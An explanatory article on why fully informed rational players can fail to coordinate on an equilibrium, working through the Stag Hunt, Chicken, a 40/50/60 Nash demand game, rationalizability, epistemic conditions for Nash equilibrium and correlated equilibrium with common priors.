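# Equilibrium selection failure among fully informed rational agents

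## Games with several equilibria, and how rational players can miss them all

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. An equilibrium is a stable outcome, meaning that no player has a reason to back out of it alone. Many games have more than one, and equilibrium selection is the problem of saying which one the players will reach. Two friends who have lost each other in a city could meet equally well at the station or at the café where they had lunch. Two people dividing a sum of money could settle on an even split or on sixty-forty. If the players expect different equilibria, each can act sensibly on their own expectation and together they can fail to reach any equilibrium, even when they know every fact about their situation and reason without error.

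### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. For some purposes, only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that 3, 2 and 1 rank three outcomes as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do. A player who is unsure what will happen needs more than an order, because she has to weigh a good outcome against the chance of a bad one. An action's expected utility is the sum of the payoffs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability she gives that outcome. A rational player, in the economist's sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility given her beliefs.

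In all the games below, the players move simultaneously, meaning that each chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. One firm may settle its marketing campaign months before a rival does, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it makes its own. The players also have complete information, meaning that the rules, the available actions and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge. Everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Being "fully informed" means having only this information, which does not include knowing what the other player is about to do.

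A player's best response is an action that gives her the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. A Nash equilibrium, defined by John Nash in 1950, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) say that a set of strategies passes this test if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at once. They also describe an equilibrium as an agreement that enforces itself once the players have reached it. This explains why players stay in an equilibrium, but not how they reach it.

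An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Equilibria need not be efficient. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. The players predict each other correctly and reach that equilibrium, so the inefficient outcome is not a selection failure, which requires a game with at least two equilibria.

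### Matching, hunting and swerving

The simplest such game is a pure coordination game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) presents it with two players, Ann and Bob. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right. Up-left and down-right are both equilibria, and neither player cares which they reach. Ann should choose up if she thinks Bob is more likely to choose left, and down if she thinks he is more likely to choose right. Suppose she expects right while Bob expects up. She chooses down, he chooses left, and both get 0. Each strategy belongs to an efficient equilibrium, but the two together do not form one. This is called miscoordination, and it occurs here even though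 the players have no conflict of interest.

In the Stag Hunt, which takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Clifton's version has these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer to share the stag, but going for it is risky. A hunter who gives probability *p* to the other's choosing stag expects 3*p* from stag and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from hare, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* uses payoffs of 5 for a shared stag, −1 for hunting stag alone and 1 for hunting hare whatever the other does, so the threshold is one third. In the game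 theorist Robert Aumann's version, which *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes, the payoffs are 9 for a shared stag, 8 for hunting hare alone, 7 for hunting hare when the other does too, and 0 for hunting stag alone, so a hunter needs to be more than seven-eighths sure that the other will choose stag. Hunters who agree about the best outcome can therefore still both go for hares, and if only one is confident enough to hunt stag, he hunts alone and catches nothing.

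Chicken adds a conflict of interest. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Again the numbers are Clifton's.

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. A driver who thinks the other will swerve with probability *p* expects a payoff of 11*p* − 10 from driving on and *p* − 1 from swerving, so driving on is better when *p* is above 0.9. If each driver is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both drive on and crash. There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, and Clifton notes that a crash can result either from that equilibrium or from the players' failure to coordinate on one.

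The Battle of the Sexes has the same conflict with lower stakes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the concert and he prefers the play. Each values an evening together at their own favourite at 2, an evening together at the other's favourite at 1, and an evening apart at 0. If she thinks he is equally likely to go to either, she expects 1 from the concert and 0.5 from the play. He reasons the same way about the play, so each goes to their own favourite and they spend the evening apart.

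Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes have the features of a bargaining problem, in which everyone prefers some agreement to none but the players rank the efficient agreements differently. The advice "aim for what is best for everybody" would identify an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but not in a bargaining problem, where no agreement is best for everybody. Mailath (1998) notes that the many equilibria of a competitive economy tend to share properties such as efficiency, while the equilibria of a game often differ dramatically. Game theorists therefore have to address equilibrium selection, which economists who study markets can often ignore.

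### The Nash demand game

Bargaining over a divisible sum is the same kind of problem, but with many more equilibria. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed modeling the negotiation itself as a game of separate choices, and his published treatment of 1953 contains what economists now call the Nash demand game. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, describe its rules. Two players state their demands simultaneously and independently. If the demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what she demanded; otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome of zero.

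Let the sum be 100, and suppose that one player demands 30. The other receives whatever she demands up to 70 and nothing if she demands more, so her best response is exactly 70. For the same reason, 30 is the best response to 70. More generally, the best response to a demand of 100 − *x* is *x*, so every exact division in which both players get something is an equilibrium. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists 50-50, 70-30, 80-20 and 50.55-49.45 among them. There are also equilibria in which players randomise. If both demand the whole 100, both get nothing, but this too is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only her own demand.

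In a passage that Duman and Trockel quote, Nash wrote that the game will generally have "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points". Rasmusen observes that economists who single out the even split have to add a qualification. They call it the symmetric equilibrium, or the focal point, meaning an outcome that players expect each other to expect because it stands out. Those considerations may favor the even split, but the definition of equilibrium does not, because an 80-20 split satisfies it just as well.

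The failure is easy to calculate in a smaller version of the game, where the sum is still 100 but each player may demand only 40, 50 or 60.

| | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | **40, 60** |
| **50** | 50, 40 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **60** | **60, 40** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells in bold are the equilibria in which nobody randomises, and they are also the three efficient outcomes.

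Suppose a player thinks the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. If she demands 40, she gets it whatever the other does. If she demands 50 or 60, she gets it only when the other demands 40. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.7 × 50 = 35 from demanding 50 and 0.7 × 60 = 42 from demanding 60, so 60 is her best choice. If the other player holds the same belief about her, he also demands 60. Their demands then total 120, and both get nothing.

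A demand of 40 always brings in 40, while a demand of 60 brings in 60 only if the other player demands 40. So 60 has a higher expected payoff than 40 when the probability that the other demands 40 exceeds two thirds. For 60 to beat 50 as well, the player must think a demand of 50 less than a fifth as likely as a demand of 40. If the remaining 0.3 in the example were on 50 instead of 60, she would demand 50 and be sure of getting it. The belief of 0.7 is only just above two thirds. Had both players put 0.6 on 40 and 0.4 on 60, a demand of 60 would have been worth 36, and both would have demanded 40. They would have left 20 unclaimed, and each would have wished that she had asked for 60. This is also miscoordination, but the players lose much less than when both demand 60.

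Neither player in the example is obviously greedy. Each expects 42, and 100 is enough to give both players that much. Each could also reasonably think that the other might demand 40, since 40 is the best response to a demand of 60. Each of the three demands is a best response to some demand that is itself a best response, so a player cannot rule any of them out merely by assuming that the other is rational.

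### Uncertainty about the game and uncertainty about the player

Neither player knew the other's choice. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty. In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) report that the economist Adam Brandenburger defined it in 1996 as uncertainty about the purposeful behaviour of the other players. Brandenburger contrasted it with structural uncertainty, which concerns the facts of the game, such as the payoffs, the other side's strength and how long it can hold out.

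Well-known explanations of costly conflict often appeal to structural uncertainty. Clifton lists three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave for why rational states go to war: they cannot credibly commit to a settlement, they have private information about their chances and reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide the thing in dispute. None of these applies to the demand game. Players automatically receive compatible demands, so they don't have to rely on promises, neither has private information, and they can divide the sum efficiently in three ways. Bargaining still fails, and only strategic uncertainty remains to explain why.

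Players who know all the facts of a game can still be uncertain about what the others will do. *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (Morris and Shin, 2002) starts from a thought experiment that the economist Lawrence Summers put to an audience in 2000. Everyone has lent a borrower $10. Those who stay in gain $1 if he remains solvent and lose the $10 if he goes bankrupt, and those who withdraw neither gain nor lose. Every lender knows all this, but what each should do depends on how many others will withdraw. Staying is worthwhile only if the lender thinks the probability of solvency is above 10/11. Morris and Shin then model such choices with players whose costs of taking part differ slightly, and let the differences shrink towards zero, so that uncertainty about the costs disappears. In the simplest case of this model, a player at the point of indifference regards every level of participation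 by the others, from none to all, as equally likely, however small the differences become.

Standard analysis tends to hide this because it starts from equilibrium. Bruttel and colleagues observe that concepts like Nash equilibrium assume that there is no strategic uncertainty. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to the other's actions. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) shows that in a two-player game, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. Full information and rationality supply the first two conditions but not the third. The third would undermine the players' beliefs in the example, because if each knew that the other put 0.7 on 40 and 0.3 on 60, each could work out that the other was about to demand 60 and could no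 longer believe that 40 was the more likely demand.

### Before and after the result

Whether the players made a mistake depends on whether we judge them ex ante, by what each believed when she chose, or ex post, by what actually happened. Ex ante, demanding 60 was correct, since its expected value was 42 and no other demand was worth more than 40. Ex post, it was a mistake for both players, since either could have had 40 by asking for it when the other demanded 60.

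The gap between the two judgements raises the question of whether this kind of failure is a form of misperception. Neither player had any fact about the game wrong. Each thought it more likely than not that the other would demand 40, and neither did, but each also gave a probability of 0.3 to what happened. The outcome does not prove those estimates wrong, just as rain does not prove a forecast wrong if it gave a 30 per cent chance of rain.

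Neither better arithmetic nor more information about the payoffs would have helped the two players of the 40/50/60 game, who could not predict each other's choices or bind themselves in advance. More capable agents may be able to do both. Clifton, writing about advanced AI systems, expects changes in how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another, and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the power of those involved. It is not obvious whether two agents with these abilities would use them to reach the same equilibrium, or whether each would use them to hold out for the one it prefers.

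## What common knowledge of rationality rules out

In the 40/50/60 game, a player cannot rule out any of her opponent's demands merely by assuming that he is rational. She could also assume that he knows she is rational, that he knows she knows he is, and so on without end. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies remain possible under this stronger assumption, and called them rationalizable. Very few strategies are rationalizable in some games, but nearly all are in the demand game.

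### Deleting what no belief supports

Bernheim assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the other's choices, and that it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected utility given those probabilities. These assumptions do not determine which probabilities a player should assign, but they exclude some. A player would contradict herself if she believed that the other was rational and also thought he might do something that no rational player would do.

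Common knowledge of rationality rules out strategies in rounds. The first round deletes each player's strategies that are not a best response to any belief about the other's choice. Rational players never use those strategies, so nobody should give them any probability. Some of the remaining strategies may have been best responses only to beliefs that gave weight to the deleted ones. The next round deletes these as well, and the process repeats until a round deletes nothing. The remaining strategies are rationalizable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first round deletes cooperation and leaves only mutual defection.

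The procedure can also take many rounds. Bernheim applies it to firms that must each choose an output before they know what their competitors will produce. Suppose, for example, the profit on each unit is 100 minus the total output of all the firms. A firm that expects its competitors to produce a total of *r* expects to earn *q*(100 − *q* − *r*) from an output of *q*, which is highest at *q* = (100 − *r*)/2. If there are two firms, neither has a reason to produce more than 50, the best response to a competitor that produces nothing. Once both know this, neither has a reason to produce less than 25. The next round rules out outputs above 37.5, and the one after that rules out outputs below 31.25. The range closes in on 33⅓, the equilibrium output, so here common knowledge of rationality is enough to reach equilibrium.

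With three firms, the procedure stops after one round. Each firm's two competitors may each produce up to 50, so their total can be anything from 0 to 100. The best responses to those totals cover every output from 50 down to 0. Every output in that range is therefore rationalizable, although the game still has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 25.

### Why every demand survives

In the 40/50/60 game, 40 is the best response to 60, 50 is the best response to 50, and 60 is the best response to 40. The first round therefore deletes nothing, and neither do later rounds, since they depend on earlier deletions. All nine pairs of demands are compatible with common knowledge of rationality, although only three are equilibria. A player who can reason to any depth can rule out no more than one who stops after a single step.

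This is a general weakness of the procedure in games with many equilibria. A strategy that belongs to an equilibrium always survives, because it is a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy, which survives for the same reason. In the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes, every action belongs to some equilibrium, so the procedure deletes nothing there either. In the full demand game, any demand *x* between 0 and 100 belongs to the equilibrium in which the other player demands 100 − *x*. Even the extremes survive, because demanding 100 is the best response to a demand of 0, and demanding 0 is a best response to a demand of 100, though only because every demand earns nothing against 100.

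Counting a demand of 0 as rational is odd, since a demand of 50 never pays less and often pays more. Bernheim accepts that his criterion allows strategies like this, and suggests a stricter version in which each player must give at least a tiny probability to everything the other might do. Pearce also proposes a stronger criterion, for players who are "cautious" as well as rational. If the players of the demand game must name whole dollars, Bernheim's stricter version removes 0, because a demand of 50 now has some chance of paying, but it keeps every demand from 1 to 100. Even 100 is still the best demand for a player who is almost sure that the other will also demand 100, and who thinks an accidental demand of 0 is far more likely than any other accident.

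### A chain of reasons for demanding 60

Suppose that Ann and Bob play the 40/50/60 game and that Ann demands 60. Her reasons could run as follows.

1. Ann demands 60 because she expects Bob to demand 40.
2. She expects 40 from him because she thinks he expects her to demand 60, and 40 is the best response to 60.
3. She thinks he expects 60 from her because she thinks he believes that she expects 40 from him, and 60 is the best response to 40.
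4. She thinks he believes this because she thinks he believes that she believes that he expects 60 from her.

The steps alternate between 40 and 60 forever. Everyone in them chooses a best response, so Ann never has to suppose that anyone is irrational or suspects anyone else of being irrational. If Bob reasons the same way about Ann, he also demands 60, and both get nothing. Ann was right that Bob was rational and that he believed she was, but at step 2 she was wrong about which demand he expected from her.

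The players do not need to be as certain as Ann, whose certainty may make this look like mere overconfidence. Bernheim, who uses similar cycles, calls such exact forecasts unrealistic. In the example from the previous section, however, each player gave probability 0.7 to a demand of 40 and 0.3 to a demand of 60. To see that these beliefs are compatible with common knowledge of rationality, suppose there are only two kinds of player.

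| Kind of player | Belief about the other player | Best demand |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Resigned with probability 0.7, confident with probability 0.3 | 60 |
| Resigned | Certainly confident | 40 |

A confident player's best demand is 60, which has an expected value of 42, as before. A resigned player is sure the other player will demand 60, so her best demand is 40. Both kinds are rational and nobody thinks any other kind exists, so each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Yet when two confident players meet, both demand 60 and get nothing. These beliefs are even consistent with a common prior, a single probability distribution from which both players start.

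### What equilibrium requires in addition

Suppose Ann and Bob are both confident players. Ann thinks Bob is probably certain that she will demand 60, but he thinks she will probably demand 40. Brandenburger and Aumann's two-player theorem therefore does not apply to them. It says that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, that both are rational, and each other's conjectures. Neither has to know that the other knows these things. Ann and Bob know far more than this about the payoffs and each other's rationality, but that does not make up for not knowing each other's conjectures.

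To prove this, suppose Ann thinks Bob might demand 40. She knows that he is rational, and she knows his payoffs and his conjecture about her, so she would rule out 40 if it were not a best response to that conjecture. The same holds for every demand that either player thinks possible. Each player's conjecture therefore gives weight only to best responses to the other's conjecture, which is the condition for two randomised strategies to form an equilibrium.

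Even this does not guarantee that the players' demands will be compatible, because the theorem is only about what they expect each other to do. Suppose each expects the other to demand 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, and each knows that the other expects this. Demanding 40 has an expected payoff of 40, demanding 60 has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 60 = 40, and demanding 50 has an expected payoff of only 33⅓. Since 40 and 60 are both best responses, the conjectures form an equilibrium. But neither player has a reason to prefer either demand, so both may choose 60 and get nothing while meeting every condition of the theorem. To be sure that their actions form an equilibrium, the players need to know each other's choices. Brandenburger and Aumann note that rational players who know these choices and their own payoffs are always in equilibrium.

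With three or more players, the theorem needs two further conditions: a common prior, and common rather than mutual knowledge of the conjectures. Without them, two players may disagree about what a third will do. Even if they agree about each player separately, their conjectures may not form an equilibrium. In one of Brandenburger and Aumann's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins if they match, and Colin wins if they don't. A third player, Matt, can take a sure payoff of 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. All of them think that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. In equilibrium the two choices would be independent, so the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt would refuse it. But Matt believes that the choices will match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The payoffs,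 the players' rationality and all their conjectures are common knowledge, yet the conjectures do not form an equilibrium, because the players have no common prior. Brandenburger and Aumann also construct failures in which the players have a common prior but their knowledge of the conjectures stops at some finite level, however high.

### Why reasoning does not supply the missing knowledge

The rules and payoffs of a game do not specify a player's conjecture, so Ann could deduce Bob's conjecture from them only if they left a rational player just one possible conjecture. In the 40/50/60 game they exclude none, because every way of dividing probability among the three demands is compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

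Brandenburger and Aumann ask how anybody could know what another player thinks, and give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows those statistics, so she knows his conjecture about her. Brandenburger and Aumann don't want to make too much of the example, and it offers little help to players who have only their reasoning to rely on. The buyer's knowledge depends on information about past sales, and two strangers without such information could not make up for it by reasoning better.

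Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, doubts that perfectly rational players could form conjectures at all. To predict Bob, Ann has to predict his prediction of her, which depends on his prediction of her prediction of him, and so on. Consistent chains of belief support demands of 40, 50 and 60, and none gives Ann a reason to adopt it over the others. Sugden contrasts this with forecasting rain in Norwich, where meteorologists may disagree but can each justify a forecast with climate records, air pressures and a theory of the weather. A player who knows only that her opponent is rational has no comparable evidence. He concludes that common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption in games like these, because it requires players to hold probabilities that they may have no way of forming.

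That conclusion is probably too strong. The confident and resigned players hold definite beliefs, and their rationality can be common knowledge without contradiction. Sugden's regress does show that their beliefs must have some source besides their rationality, such as experience, habit or temperament. Two equally rational players can therefore expect different things because their experiences or temperaments differ.

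### If everyone knew the theory of rational play

There is an older argument that rational players must reach an equilibrium. Suppose a correct theory of rational play singles out exactly one strategy for each player in every game. Perfect reasoners can work out the theory, so Ann and Bob each know which strategy is rational for the other. If Ann's strategy were not a best response to Bob's, she could do better by choosing another, so hers would not be the rational one. The same is true of Bob's, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For example, a theory on which both players should demand 60 would be self-defeating, because a player who expected the other to follow it would demand 40.

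Nash defended equilibrium in roughly this way in his 1950 doctoral thesis, assuming that a rational prediction should be unique. Sugden traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, and reports that Michael Bacharach gave a formal proof in 1987. If its premise is right, the argument also explains how Ann could know Bob's conjecture. He would expect her to do whatever the theory singles out, and she could deduce that.

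But the argument assumes that the theory singles out one strategy for each player. As Sugden points out, it proves that if a game has a unique rational solution, that solution is an equilibrium, but it does not prove that a unique solution exists. He calls the assumption that every game has one an "act of faith". Suppose the correct theory counts 40, 50 and 60 as rational demands. Both players can know this theory and still be unable to predict each other's demand, so knowing it gives neither a reason to depart from it, and it permits both to demand 60. Rationalizability is such a theory, and it is not self-defeating when everyone knows it. A principle such as symmetry might narrow the three demands to one, but it would go beyond common knowledge of rationality and need its own defence.

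Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a unique outcome, even when a game has only one equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example in which the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, while two players who avoid it and try to outguess each other can expect 3.5 each if they are equally good at guessing. He shows that their strategies are rationalizable.

In *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, Hu and Kaneko (2026) defend equilibrium against this criticism. On their reading of Nash, a player's strategy must be best against *every* choice she predicts the other player might make, whereas a rationalizable strategy need only be best against *some* choice. They object that rationalizability lets a player pick a prediction arbitrarily and suppose the other player does the same. They argue that under Nash's criterion,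 she treats the other player as an independent decision-maker and must take all of that player's possible choices into account.

This is a reasonable complaint about Ann's chain, which gives her no ground for expecting 40 rather than 60, but the stricter criterion gives her no ground for a definite expectation either. In the 40/50/60 game, it is met when one player demands 40 and the other 60, when both demand 50, or when the first demands 60 and the other 40. The three cannot be merged, because a demand of 60 is best against 40 but not against 50 or 60. Hu and Kaneko accept that in such games a player cannot reach a definite decision from the payoffs and logic alone and needs something more, such as a social norm. They regard this as a limit of Nash's theory, not a defect in it. The economist Leif Johansen, whose 1982 defence of equilibrium they reconstruct, stated his postulates for games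 with a unique equilibrium, so his argument did not cover the demand game.

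## Whether incompatible expectations are a kind of misperception

When two people's expectations clash, at least one of them seems to have got something wrong. Suppose Ann and Bob both demand 60 in the 40/50/60 game because each thinks the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3. They seem to have misjudged each other. If that is all that happened, their failure is an ordinary mistake, which better information or more careful thought should prevent.

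"Misperception" can mean at least three things. A person may hold a false belief about a fact, for example that the sum on the table is 120. Her probabilities may be badly calibrated, so that things she considers 70 per cent likely happen much more or less often than that. Or she may believe something that her evidence does not support, whether or not it is true. Ann and Bob may have made none of these mistakes.

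### Testing the failed deal

Ann is not wrong about any fact of the game, and she knows that Bob might demand 60. If she were certain that he would demand 40, as she was in the previous section, her belief would be false when he demanded 60. False beliefs can therefore cause this failure, but it can also happen without them.

One failed deal cannot show whether players' expectations are calibrated, because calibration is measured over many meetings. Confident players demand 60, while resigned players are certain of facing a confident one and demand 40. Suppose there are 17 meetings between a first and a second player. Only the first player is confident in seven of them, only the second in another seven, and both in the remaining three. Confident first players appear in ten meetings and face a resigned opponent in seven, so the 0.7 probability they assign to facing one is exactly right. The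 same is true of confident second players, and the resigned players' certainty is also correct. Yet deals still fail in the three meetings where both players are confident.

If everybody were confident, nobody would demand 40, every deal would fail, and a forecast of 0.7 would be very inaccurate. Ann cannot tell by reasoning which of these populations she lives in.

Whether her belief is warranted depends on her evidence. If 70 of the last 100 strangers she dealt with demanded 40 and the other 30 demanded 60, 0.7 is a sensible estimate. If she has no evidence about how people play, one could fairly call 0.7 unwarranted, but so would be any other definite expectation, including a firm expectation of 50, which would have led to an even split if Bob had shared it. Unwarranted expectations therefore cannot explain why some pairs fail, since pairs that succeed have them too.

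### The argument that error must be involved

Someone who suspects misperception in disguise may feel that these tests miss the obvious point. The argument would go like this:

1. Ann gave substantial probability to a demand that Bob was not going to make, and Bob did the same with her.
2. Had they known better, they would have made compatible demands and settled.
3. So error caused the failure.

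The argument treats Bob's demand as a fact that Ann got wrong. He had not yet chosen when she formed her belief, but this is a weak objection by itself. People can forecast future events well or badly, and if Bob's temperament already made 60 inevitable, there was something for Ann to find out. A stronger objection is that Bob's demand depends on what he expects from her. He demands 60 only because he thinks Ann will probably demand 40. If he learned that she was about to demand 60, he would demand 40 himself.

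This matters for the claim that they would have settled if they had known better. Suppose a friend tells Ann that Bob is about to demand 60. She demands 40, and they have a deal. If the friend tells only Bob that Ann is about to demand 60, he demands 40, and they have a different deal. But if the friend tells both at once, both switch to 40. They leave 20 unclaimed, and what the friend told them is no longer true. If the friend then reports the new plans, both go back to 60.

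Only the three equilibria, 40-60, 50-50 and 60-40, would break this cycle. So "had they known better" could refer to any of them, and they differ in how much each player gets. Saying which one the players should have foreseen would require solving the selection problem.

Ignorance also does not imply error. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket would have picked other numbers had she known the result, but she need not have misjudged her chances. Errors can even help the person who makes them: if Ann wrongly believes that Bob is certain to demand 60, she will demand 40 and be sure of a deal. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) contains a three-player game in which players who share a common prior and process their information correctly get 1 each, while players who make certain mistakes can get 3 each.

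### A deal that fails although every belief is correct

The 40/50/60 game provides the clearest counterexample. Ann and Bob each roll a die in private, demand 40 if it shows one to four, and demand 60 if it shows five or six. Each knows the other is doing this, and so correctly expects a demand of 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3. As calculated in the previous section, demands of 40 and 60 are then equally good and a demand of 50 is worse, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

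| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann demands 40** | 4/9 of the time: 40 each | 2/9 of the time: 40 for Ann, 60 for Bob |
| **Ann demands 60** | 2/9 of the time: 60 for Ann, 40 for Bob | 1/9 of the time: nothing |

The deal fails one time in nine. Each player averages 40, although an even split would have given each 50. Of the 20 they lose between them on average, about 11 comes from failed deals and about 9 from the times when both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed.

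Neither player in this example has a false belief. Their probabilities are perfectly calibrated and are exactly the ones justified by what each knows about the other's die. Ann could do better if she saw Bob's die before choosing, but then the moves would no longer be simultaneous. If both could see both dice, they would know when they were about to demand 60 each. One would then have to give way, and each would prefer it to be the other.

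Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. He also points out that a player who randomises in equilibrium gains nothing by it and does so only to keep the others from deviating.

The example also works without dice. Aumann credits the first step away from them to John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only she knows, each can have a single best action while appearing to the others to randomise. Aumann drops even the private payoffs. On his interpretation, each player knows what she will do, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it. Bob might come from a population in which two people in three deliberately demand 40 and the rest deliberately demand 60. If Ann comes from a similar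 population and the two meet at random, the numbers in the table stay the same.

So a deal can fail without misperception in any of the three senses. We can't infer from this how many real failures are of this kind, and one in nine is far fewer than in the population of confident players, where every deal fails.

### Traffic lights and common priors

Aumann's work shows how often the deal could fail if nobody were in error and the players had a common prior, so that their beliefs differed only because their information did.

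The answer uses correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only her own action. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can raise her expected payoff by disobeying her instruction while the others follow theirs.

For example, two drivers who meet at a traffic light are playing Chicken, with giving way in place of swerving. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red and will give way, so with the payoffs used earlier, she gets 1 by driving on and 0 by giving way. A driver who sees red knows that the other is coming, so she loses 1 by giving way and 10 by driving on. Both obey the light out of self-interest, and they never crash.

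The device can also give players only partial information about each other's signals. In Aumann's version of Chicken, drivers get 6 each if both give way, 7 and 2 if one drives on while the other gives way, and 0 each if they crash. A light could have three equally likely settings: red for both drivers, green for the first only, and green for the second only. A driver who sees red thinks the other is equally likely to see red or green. Giving way is then worth 4 on average and driving on is worth 3.5, so she gives way. Each driver averages 5, which is more than the 4.5 from an ordinary light or the 4⅔ from the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

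Aumann proved that rational players with a common prior behave as if they had a correlating device, even if there isn't one. In his model, each possible state of the world specifies what every player knows and does. The players share a prior over these states, and in every state each player maximises her expected payoff given what she knows, so their rationality is common knowledge. The resulting probability distribution over combinations of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

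The short proof treats the state of the world as the device and each player's action as her instruction. Because each player is maximising her expected payoff, she cannot expect to do better by departing from her instruction. Aumann also shows the converse, that every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way. The 17 meetings of confident and resigned players are an example, with the players' temperaments in place of the lights.

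In the 40/50/60 game, this limits how often deals can fail. A player who demands 60 must get it at least two thirds of the time, or she would do better to demand 40. If the players use only 40 and 60, then for every time both demand 60, there must be at least two times when only Ann does and two when only Bob does, so at most one deal in five can fail. Allowing demands of 50 does not change this limit. Deals fail one time in nine with the dice and three times in 17 with the confident and resigned players, both below the limit. Common knowledge of rationality and a common prior therefore allow deals to fail in this game, but no more than 20 per cent of the time.

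Without a common prior, there is no such ceiling. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that common knowledge of rationality still leads to a kind of correlated equilibrium in which each player may have her own beliefs about how the correlating device works. In their proof, a mediator recommends an action to each player. Suppose he recommends 60 to both Ann and Bob, and each is sure that he recommended 40 to the other. They both follow the recommendation and get nothing. If they hold such beliefs every time they meet, every deal fails.

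Brandenburger and Dekel's result also applies to what the players expect to earn. If one rationalizable belief lets Ann expect 60 and another lets Bob expect 60, they can hold these beliefs at the same time, even though there is only 100 to divide. Aumann gives an example in which players with different priors both expect to win 3 in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. He accepts that this is logically consistent but thinks it involves a "conceptual inconsistency between the players" that hides their conflict of interest.

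### Whether rational people must share a prior

If rationality required a common prior, at least one of two players with different priors would hold a belief that her evidence did not warrant. The misperception view would then be right about populations in which more than one deal in five fails, but still wrong about the dice.

Aumann's main argument is that probabilities should be based on information, so two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He contrasts probabilities with tastes, which are personal, so it would be silly to ask an expert what one's own tastes should be, though it makes sense to ask how likely something is.

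Economists call this position the Harsanyi doctrine. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Harsanyi thought criteria such as simplicity, or the principle of indifference, could determine the correct prior. The principle of indifference is that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. Applying it to the 40/50/60 game leads to a contradiction. If Ann gives each of Bob's demands probability 1/3, her expected payoff is 40 from demanding 40, 33⅓ from demanding 50 and 20 from demanding 60, so she demands 40. Bob follows the same principle and also demands 40. But if Ann knows that Bob follows it, she can predict his demand with certainty, so she should not have given equal probabilities to all three.

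Hédoin argues more generally that Ann can rely on a criterion for choosing priors only if she believes that Bob relies on it too, and that the theory of rational choice gives her no grounds for that belief. The argument resembles Sugden's regress of predictions.

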